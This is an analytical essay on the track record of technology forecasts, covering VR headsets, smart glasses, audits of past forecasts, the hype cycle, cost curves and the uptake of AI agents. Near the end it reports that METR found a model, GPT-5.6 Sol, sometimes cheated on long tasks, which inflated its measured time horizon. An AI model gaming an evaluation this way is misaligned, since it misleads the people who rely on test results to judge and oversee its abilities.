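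The more persuasive version of the defence is that headsets are too heavy and uncomfortable. Omdia's Qiran Ju thinks that people will accept a less immersive device if it is less trouble to use, which would explain why sales of display glasses are growing while headset sales fall. Meta plans to sell VR glasses that weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as a Quest 3, from spring 2027. They look like an imperfect test of the idea because they will cost $1,299.99 and need a cable to a separate computing unit. If they sell badly, supporters could blame the price. A device as light as these glasses and as cheap as a Quest would be a better test, but nobody has announced one.

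Others argue that smart glasses are VR's successor. Ubrani (2026), in *Smart Glasses Surge*, reports that companies shipped about 2.25 million glasses without displays in the first quarter of 2026, up 167% from a year earlier and close to the 2.7 million shipped in all of 2024. He calls 2026 the year smart glasses become mainstream. Growth seems to have slowed in the second quarter. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) gives IDC's count as 3.547 million, with the first decline in China, though "smart eyewear" may not cover the same products as Ubrani's figure.

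Llamas, Ubrani's colleague at IDC, expects the contest between Meta, Apple and Google over glasses to resemble the one between smartphone makers around 2010. This is the same succession argument, now applied to glasses. It does not support Goldman's forecast, because Goldman's analysts did not use "head-mounted display" to mean sunglasses with a camera and a speaker.

IDC forecasts that the wide category will grow to about 20 million devices in 2026 and 51 million in 2030. If it then kept growing at the same 26.5% a year, it would pass Goldman's 125 million in 2034, nine years late. Such sustained growth is doubtful, partly because, as Ubrani points out, persuading people who do not need glasses to wear them all day is much harder than persuading them to carry a phone. If the buyers are mostly people who already wear glasses, the market will stay much smaller than the smartphone's.

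Supporters of VR could commit to a specific number. If IDC's headset tracker recorded more than 11.2 million devices a year by 2028, without a pandemic, the market would at least have recovered, and a rise in the number of headsets in active use would show that people were keeping them. Smart glasses would need to reach 50 million a year by 2030 to match IDC's forecast.

Even that would not show that glasses are a platform. The Apple Watch sold well but is still an accessory to the phone. Today's smart glasses also depend on a phone for most of what they do, and IDC lists their immature app ecosystems among the obstacles. Stronger evidence would be developers making a living from applications that only work on glasses, or owners leaving their phones at home.

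## How often forecasts of new technologies come true

Voice search, chatbots and virtual reality are famous cases, but forecasts often become famous because they failed. Measuring how often technology forecasts fail in general requires grading every forecast in a large collection. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, graded a list that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded forecasts from many kinds of published documents. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, graded what writers of the 1990s had expected armies to have by 2020.

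| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges' average grade was "okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts, up to about 20 years ahead | The event happened close to the forecast year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast for 2020 | The technology existed somewhere in the world | 76% |

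The gap between 14% and 76% is probably due more to differences in what counted as a correct forecast than to the forecasters' skill. Goldman Sachs's forecast for virtual reality was off by a factor of more than ten, but if it had predicted only that headsets would be on sale by 2025, it would have received full marks under Kott and Perconti's rule.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener called the innovations they forecast "very likely" by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes Albright's audit, in which judges graded each innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". An innovation counted as a hit if its average grade was 2 or lower. This rule is erratic near the cutoff. An innovation with seven 2s and one 3 averages 2.125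 and counts as a miss, while one with four 1s and four 3s averages 2 and counts as a hit.

The judges' favourites included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers". Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did worst.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list of 100 "very likely" innovations. They may not have meant this as a probability, but Muehlhauser inferred one from their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Applying that factor to the odds gives a range of 17% to 83%, so the "very likely" innovations should each have had a probability above 83%, but about 45% of them came true.

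Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. He thought forecasters in 1967 could see where computing was heading because computing power had been steadily rising and its cost steadily falling.

The economist John Kay, writing about the same forecasts, gives a reason to doubt that computing was easier to predict. Someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress would have greatly overestimated later progress in materials, transport, medicine and daily life, and underestimated it only in electronics. If he is right, forecasters who were optimistic about every field would have scored well in electronics, where progress sped up, without any special knowledge of it.

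The computing forecasts were also too general to help a platform forecaster. Mainframes, minicomputers or PCs could all have fulfilled Kahn and Wiener's forecast of "pervasive business use of computers", which did not specify the type of computer.

### Grading the date

According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon. A forecast made in 2010 for 2015 had a margin of a year and a half, and one for 2030 had six years. Long-range forecasts had much wider margins but still succeeded far less often.

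Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts, including the type of technology and the kind of publication, and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate. Expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that happened at all, on time or not, so the team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

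The methods that did well extended measured trends, such as a price or a performance figure recorded every year. Their success gives little support to the periodicity argument, which also uses numbers to forecast a date but relies on a handful of platform dates that the analyst has chosen.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is weaker evidence against a general optimism than it seems, because timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened. The comparison leaves out forecasts such as human hibernation by 2000, which was too optimistic by an unknown number of years.

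### Grading the technology alone

Kott and Perconti drew their 81 forecasts from five very different sources, including a news magazine, the reports of a US Army project and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts on a scale from 0 to 1. A technology scored 1 if a finished system had passed its tests, a company was selling it, or anyone was using it, even experimentally.

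The average of 0.76 supports Kott and Perconti's view that long-range forecasts can help research managers decide what to fund. They also tried an even looser standard, counting a forecast as right if it pointed to an area of research that had advanced and was still active. By this standard, which forecasts of virtual reality would easily meet, 89% were right.

Forecasts about information technology were again more accurate. Those about sensors, command systems and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Part of that gap arises because the list includes forecasts that contradict each other. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun to operate on an aircraft by 2020, and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms, so almost certainly one would be right and the other wrong. Two other forecasts disagreed in a similar way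 about lasers. These four are among the nine forecasts about direct-fire weapons, which averaged 0.50.

Kott and Perconti prefer to grade forecasts on a technology's readiness because grading adoption mixes the technology's maturity with market conditions. That is sensible for an army deciding what to research, but a platform's success depends mostly on market conditions. The Apple Vision Pro, for example, is a finished product that anyone can buy, but few developers build for it.

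### Forecasts that nobody graded

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed these audits for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and paid the team behind Fye's study for a new study of long-range forecasts. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

One reason is that vague forecasts never enter the sample. Muehlhauser's examples include a 1964 prediction of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Nadella's forecast of bots "in the years to come" would have been excluded too.

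Many precise forecasts are also never verified. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger 2012 study that extended the project behind Fye's paper. Analysts found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess and verified whether 1,055 of them had come true. If, for example, 40% of those had, the rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on the unverified half. Failures are probably overrepresented in that half, since a product that never appeared leaves fewer documents than one that launched.

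A hit rate is also hard to interpret without a base rate. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) cites a test in which Khanbayov and Kurban fixed their criteria for spotting emerging research topics on data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to 2023–2025. Of the topics they picked, 27% emerged, compared with 13.5% of all topics, so their method roughly doubled the chance of a good pick. Neither Albright's 45% nor Kott and Perconti's 76% comes with such a comparison. Fye's team did compare its forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find the comparison convincing.

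The audits also check only the predictions forecasters made, so they miss the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a "far more profound limitation" than the others. A forecaster could score 100% by listing safe innovations and leaving out the internet.

Measured accuracy also depends on who does the grading. The futurist Ray Kurzweil judged 78% of his predictions "dead on", according to the blog Hinesight, while the software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Different selections of predictions may explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it. Self-grading can be stricter than Kurzweil's. The annual State of AI Report makes forecasts that are written to be graded and cover only the coming year, the shortest horizon of any record here. By its own count, 33 of 69 (48%) came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed.

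### Tablets and Windows Phone

Forecasts of growing markets are more like platform forecasts than forecasts of hibernation or laser weapons are. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, reviewed such market forecasts from the American business press for his book *Megamistakes* (1989). People usually cite the book for the finding that about four in five failed, but an earlier article by Schnaars and Conrad Berenson on some ninety forecasts put the failures at only a little over half. Schnaars blamed forecasters' fascination with technology, which led them to neglect whether a new product's benefits would justify its price to customers.

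Market research firms have better data than journalists, but their forecasts can also be wrong. In May 2013 IDC forecast that tablets would outsell PCs by 2015. Tablet shipments peaked at about 230 million in 2014 and fell to about 207 million in 2015, when companies shipped about 276 million PCs, even though PC sales had dropped faster than IDC expected. By 2024 tablet shipments were below 150 million. IDC had extrapolated from the rapid growth that followed Apple making tablets popular three years earlier. Shipments rise quickly while households buy their first tablet, then depend on how soon they replace it, and people kept their tablets for years.

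IDC published its phone forecast in March 2011, a month after Nokia, then the largest phone maker, announced that it would move its smartphones to Microsoft's Windows Phone.

| System | IDC's forecast share for 2015 | Actual share in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 45% | about 81% |
| Windows Phone | 21% | about 2% |
| iPhone | 15% | about 16% |
| BlackBerry | 14% | under 1% |

IDC was right that Nokia's old system, Symbian, would vanish, and almost exactly right about the iPhone. It expected Nokia's customers to follow the company to Windows, but they bought Android phones instead. Gartner published nearly the same forecast a few weeks later, putting Windows second with 19.5% of the market. The agreement between the two forecasts was little extra evidence for either, since both firms were reasoning from the same announcement.

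The State of AI Report calls this kind of miss "picking the right trend and the wrong protagonist". An argument that one platform will succeed another is vulnerable to it in a way that Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts were not.

### The hype cycle

When a forecast disappoints, its defenders often appeal to the hype cycle, a curve that the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. Expectations of a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in wide use. Gartner tells clients that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time". If most technologies followed the curve, success would usually follow disappointment, and the bots of 2016 and today's headsets would look promising.

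Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no review of how the Hype Cycle charts had performed, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). It covers the emerging-technology charts for every year from 2000 to 2016. More than 200 technologies appeared on them, over 50 of those for a single year, and only a handful moved through the stages in order. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", and that people believe otherwise because they misremember how successful technologies arrived.

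The smartphone is one of the exceptions. The writer David Gerard points out that it appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having been at the peak. Virtual reality had reached the same slope by 2017, and headset sales have since peaked at a modest level and fallen.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for the cycle and found that the evidence did not match Gartner's reports. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies mature, which would allow for technologies that go through only some of these stages.

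In 2024, *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, according to the encyclopedia article *Gartner hype cycle*. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disappointment never come out. If so, someone who backs a technology because it is in the trough will be wrong more often than right.

Gartner's analysts claim less for the hype cycle than many people who borrow it. Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on it with Fenn, told The Irish Times (*Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*) that about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau and the rest get stuck. He added that some come out of the trough under another name, as "application service providers" did when they became "software as a service". Counting those as failures would understate the curve's accuracy. But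 the technology has often changed along with its name, and treating every later success as the recovery of an earlier failure would make the curve impossible to refute.

### Error bars for costs

One kind of technology forecast does come with a tested measure of its own error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. They assumed that a technology's cost, on a logarithmic scale, changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

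log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The forecaster estimates it from the last m years and extends it τ years ahead. In the simplest version, where each year's shock is independent, the typical error grows as

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the usual size of a yearly shock. The first term under the root comes from the shocks that will pile up before the forecast falls due. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which does more damage the further it is extended. Farmer and Lafond's own model also lets one year's shock carry over into the next, which widens the errors.

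A hypothetical technology's cost falls by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of a similar size. With 20 years of records, the forecast for its cost in five years is 61% of today's, with a nine-in-ten range of 39% to 93%. For ten years ahead, the forecast is 37%, with a range of 19% to 72%. With only five years of records, the range for five years ahead widens to 31% to 119%, so the forecaster could not rule out a rise. The calculation from Dixon's two platform gaps used the same formula with τ = 1 and m = 2, which is why its range was so wide.

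Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting. They forecast costs from a past year using only what people knew by then, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. After rescaling, the errors for many technologies and horizons fell on a single distribution, so a forecaster can say in advance how far off a forecast is likely to be. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors were similar in size and in the same direction.

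The method works because people record costs every year, so a few dozen technologies provide hundreds of tests. AI prices suit it for the same reason. New platforms appear only once a decade or so, and forecasters have to choose among candidates that nobody has listed in full. Cost records also have a selection problem, because technologies that companies abandon early leave no long price series. This matters little for predicting how fast an established product will get cheaper, but a great deal for predicting which product will survive.

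Even a correct cost forecast would not have been enough to identify the winner. Headsets became cheaper and better, as Goldman's analysts expected, but sales fell. Data about rival products may not help much either. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a backtest of 2,393 predictions from 2005 to 2023 about which technological capabilities would advance in a given year. In most years, a model that used only four measures of past advances ranked the capabilities better than one that also used twenty indicators of the products on the market. The extra indicators also made the model's high-probability predictions overconfident.

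## Forecasting the uptake of AI agents

When Thompson redrew his diagram of computing eras in 2025, he put AI agents after the cloud and the phone, and many software companies now sell agents as the next platform. An agent carries out steps that a chatbot leaves to the user. A chatbot can list flights for a business trip, but the traveller still has to choose one, book it and fill in the expenses form. An agent would find a flight within the company's limits, book it and complete the form, and the traveller would see only the result. The distinction is not sharp, since many chatbots now search the web or test their own code before they answer.

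Counts of agents depend on how people define them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the consulting firm McKinsey, defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. Gartner (2025) classes software that depends on a person's input as an assistant, and says that sellers present assistants as agents. It estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of white-collar workers by the consultancy BCG, 52% said they had only a limited understanding of what agents are.

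### Forecasts with a date

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | The first agents join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Half right |
| 32% of McKinsey's respondents | AI will shrink their organisation's workforce within a year | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | 14% reported that it had |
| Gartner | 40% of business applications include task-specific agents | August 2025 | End of 2026 | Due this month |
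| Gartner | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Gartner | Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | June 2025 | 2028 | Open |
| 61% of BCG's regular AI users | Agents could do at least half of their job | 2026 | 2029 | Open |

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies", as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported. Agents did join the workforce in a weak sense. A McKinsey survey that summer (2025) found that 39% of respondents' organisations had begun experimenting with them. But no more than 10% were "scaling" agents, or taking them beyond trials, in any one business function, such as marketing or IT.

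There is little sign of the second half of Altman's forecast, that AI agents may materially change companies' output in 2025. About 37% of respondents to McKinsey's survey credited AI with any effect on operating profit that year, and the share was the same a year later. This is an imperfect test, since a company can produce more without earning more. Because Altman wrote "may", strictly nothing that happened in 2025 could have proved him wrong.

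Last year, McKinsey's respondents made a more specific forecast about their own organisations, and overestimated how many would report workforce reductions from AI by a factor of more than two. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years. This year 39% expect AI to shrink their workforce. If they overestimate by as much as last year's respondents did, about 17% will report a reduction in 2027.

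In June 2025, Gartner (2025) expected 33% of business software to include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later it expected 40% of business applications to include agents by the end of 2026, a higher share at least a year sooner. The August press release also gives the figure as "up to 40%", which any lower share would satisfy. Going from under 5% to 40% in sixteen months requires a growth rate of about 1.9 a year, five times the internet's. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a few large software companies can add agents to every product they sell, whether or not customers use them. For the same reason, meeting the forecast would be weak evidence of uptake.

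Gartner's cancellation forecast will be hard to check. Gartner gave its reasons (rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk controls) but did not define a project or a cancellation. It also gave no cancellation rate for ordinary software projects, so a 40% rate would not show that agent projects fail unusually often. Nor would it show that companies were giving up on agents, since a company that cancels three trials and keeps the fourth has still adopted one.

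Newer forecasts disagree about the direction of uptake. Most of BCG's respondents think agents could do half their job by 2029. But in the seven-country survey that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises, senior executives in most countries forecast that their firms' use of generative AI would fall over three years, and those in the United States, Britain and Germany expected the largest falls. Workers who use AI every week and executives who approve the budgets may both be reporting honestly on what they see.

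### How often people use AI at work

The longest-running regular survey of AI at work, by Gallup, counts agents and chatbots together, so its figures give only an upper limit on how many employees use agents. Gallup surveys employees online, choosing them at random from a panel that it also recruits at random. A typical wave has more than 20,000 respondents. The figures below come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026); three articles by Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025), *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026); and, for the end of 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

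| Quarter | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

In 2023, 21% of employees used AI at least occasionally. Since spring 2025, daily use has doubled while occasional use has grown by a third, so the growth now comes largely from people using AI more often. Since anyone who uses an agent daily is also using AI daily, at most about 16% of American employees use agents daily, unless many people use agents inside other software without thinking of them as AI.

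Daily use of AI is highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranges from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that 45% of workers used AI for their job at least monthly, which falls between Gallup's weekly and yearly figures. Only 9% of workers said that AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

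### Handing over whole tasks

*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, came closer to measuring agents by asking about work that AI had taken over from people. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults between 10 and 19 July, using a panel recruited by sampling postal addresses. Epoch AI chose ten common office tasks from a US Department of Labor database and asked whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that the respondent or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

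One in five respondents said yes. With a sample of that size, sampling error could shift the figure by two or three points. The 20% also combines ten tasks, of which the most common were analysing data, at 7.1%, and reading work documents, at 5.7%. A yes doesn't prove that an agent did the work, since someone who used to ask an assistant to summarise reports and now uses a chatbot would count too.

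Most people who use AI for a task still do much of it themselves. Among workers who design software, 57% use AI for that work, but only 10% give it all or nearly all of the job. For the other nine tasks, that share is below 7%. Workers kept 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but left only 6% untouched, so someone usually still reads the output.

Handing more of a task to AI seems to save time more often. Workers reported saving time in 37% of cases when AI did part of a task and in 53% when it did most or all of it. Epoch AI notes that the difference may arise because workers hand over the tasks that AI does well. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, and this share was similar however much AI did.

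Companies have also gone furthest in software. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents, and 31% of those at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, said their organisation was scaling coding agents. Outside IT, knowledge management and software engineering, few functions have got beyond trials with agents of any kind, and no function has more than about 12% of organisations scaling them.

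### Why consultancies and software sellers report more

Surveys by firms that sell AI products or advice on using them give much larger shares, mostly because of whom they ask. These firms also have an interest in high numbers.

BCG surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers in 14 markets, all at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. Two thirds were managers or leaders. Among American respondents without managerial duties, 62% used AI several times a week or more, compared with 32% in Gallup's sample, which also includes drivers, nurses and shop assistants.

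Surveys of organisations differ even more. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the Census Bureau's survey put the share of American businesses using AI at about a quarter. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while most American businesses are tiny. Executives are also more likely to know that they launched an AI programme than how many people use it.

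Surveys by software makers may leave out non-users. For Microsoft's *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026), a research firm surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries, excluding anyone who never used generative AI at work. Microsoft also found fifteen times as many active agents in its office software in March 2026 as a year earlier. It counted an agent as active if, within four weeks, the agent had completed at least one run on its own or anyone had used it on at least one day. Like the number of smart speakers in American homes, the number of active agents can rise quickly while the number of users grows slowly.

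A crude correction for the share of employees who use AI brings the surveys closer together. BCG reports that 30% of regular AI users work at companies that have integrated agents into workflows, up from 13% in 2025. If the same were true of the 32% of American employees who use AI at least a few times a week, that would be about 10% of all employees. Microsoft puts 16% of AI users in its most advanced group, whose habits include using agents for multi-step work. Applying that share to the 53% of employees who use AI at all gives 8 or 9%. Neither sample matches the American workforce, so these are rough guesses, but both put agent use nearer to one worker in ten than one in three.

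### What carries over from earlier platforms

Like generative AI, agents need no new device, and they often come as features of products people already use. This should lead people to try them quickly, but it is a much weaker guide to whether they will keep using them, as smart speakers showed.

How much employed people use AI for work varies with who pays for it. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 2,021 adults, found that 38% of employed AI users on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among those who paid for it themselves and 76% among those whose employer paid. Employers may increase work use by paying for AI, or heavy users may persuade their employers to pay, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

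AI agents are spreading first in the largest organisations. Between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of organisations scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, and stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The PC, by contrast, followed the indirect route of entry that Bresnahan and Greenstein described, spreading first among customers whom existing products served badly. The web is a partial exception to that pattern, since it reached its first big audience through PCs that people already had.

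Platforms also attract outside developers, and on earlier platforms companies mostly bought applications from them. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, however, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. If agents let customers write their own applications, they could change the software industry without creating a large new market of outside developers, and they would only loosely fit the definition of a platform used for the PC or the smartphone.

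The biggest difference is the one Evans conceded, that nobody knows how much better the models could get. Agents can take on new kinds of work within months, while they are still spreading, which moves the ceiling of any diffusion curve. They may also speed up their own improvement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a study published the same month by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The study suggests that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

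### Prices, checking and permission

AI prices are falling faster than computer prices did. In *Three Observations*, Altman estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, whereas under Moore's law the computing power available for the same money doubled every eighteen months. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about thirteenfold a year.

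Customers do not see a comparable fall in their bills. Michael Chui, a co-author of the McKinsey report, explains that the use of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. If the price falls tenfold and an agent uses thirty times as many tokens as a chatbot did, the job costs three times as much. One in five respondents said that running costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. The organisations that earn most from AI were about three times as likely as others to report that these costs had constrained their use of coding agents.

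The cost of checking does not fall with the price of tokens. Suppose a worker would need h hours for a task, an agent gets it right with probability p, and the worker takes v hours to check the result. If the result is wrong, the worker does the task from scratch. If c is the cost of running the agent, converted into hours of the worker's pay, handing over the task takes on average

c + v + (1 − p) × h

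hours, and it saves time only if c + v is less than p × h. For a one-hour task that the agent gets right half the time, running and checking together must cost less than 30 minutes. At 80% they must cost less than 48. Once c is close to zero, further price cuts make no difference, and only better reliability or quicker checking will help. The formula is generous to agents because it assumes that the worker catches every mistake.

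This explains much of coding agents' lead. Programmers can run a program's tests in seconds, so v is small, and AI companies can use the same tests to train their models. After a contract negotiation or a hiring decision, it may take months to learn whether the agent did well.

Permission is a separate obstacle, because even a capable agent cannot file an expense claim without access to the expenses system. Microsoft tells its customers to give agents identities and access rights, as they do for employees, and lists data leaks, unintended actions and unauthorised access among the new risks. Half of the BCG respondents who used AI regularly and had heard of agents said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI, and 47% named accountability as one of their top three concerns.

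Most companies have also left their work organised as it was. Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations with AI thought it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. According to Kemp, frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. Nearly three quarters of the best-performing companies in McKinsey's research had redesigned their workflows, compared with one quarter of the others. That comparison cannot show that redesign causes success, because well-run companies may be more likely both to redesign their workflows and to succeed.

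### The length of task an agent can finish

METR publishes the best-known measure of agents' abilities, the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Agents usually finish the tasks they manage several times faster than people do, so the time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone.

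METR measures it in four steps:

1. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It gives the same tasks to the agent, usually six times each.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the agent's chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

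If d is the length of a task and H the time horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (d/H)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls with length. Take a horizon of 12 hours and a made-up β of 0.6. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes and 95% of the time on tasks of about five minutes. Someone who needs reliable work should therefore plan around a much shorter time than the headline figure. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take far more tasks than it has.

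The horizon also doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours. She raised that to a median of 24 hours because recent growth looked faster, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's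 Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

Cotra's forecast comes due this month, but METR's original task set has too few long tasks to test it. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable for this reason, and Cotra's median is well above 16 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

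Another problem arose when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the model sometimes cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The gap is more than four doublings, or about eighteen months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post.

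*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's calculations while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth in horizons therefore required little improvement in AI ability, and the steady doubling since then is more impressive.

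METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that progress on some abilities remains exponential but that models are weaker where success requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Most jobs include plenty of work that requires judgment, so forecasters should not assume that a model with a horizon of several days on software tasks can replace several days of an employee's work.

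### Three methods, one forecast

The three ways of forecasting agents are easiest to compare if they all predict the same number. A good candidate is the share of McKinsey's respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue who report scaling agents in at least one function. McKinsey defines agents in the questionnaire, has published the figure for two years and will probably do so again. Epoch's figure for delegated tasks comes from a better sample and is closer to what workers do, but there has been only one survey so far, so it can't show a growth rate.

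A forecaster using the platform analogy assumes that agents will spread as fast as earlier platforms did. Adoption would then rise from 40% in mid-2026 to 43% a year later at the PC's growth rate, 48% at the smartphone's and 49% at the internet's. Those rates describe people and households, and companies may behave differently. However, this method avoids having to choose a start date for agents, which has at least as many candidates as the PC's did.

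Fitting a diffusion curve uses only the data on agents themselves. McKinsey ran its two surveys about ten months apart, and the share rose from 27% to 40%. With a ceiling of 100%, that rise implies a growth rate of about 0.69 a year, roughly twice the internet's, and a share of 57% in mid-2027. With a ceiling of 60%, the forecast is 51%. A curve through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. If each year's figure rests on about 600 people, sampling error alone widens the 57% forecast to a range of 48% to 65%.

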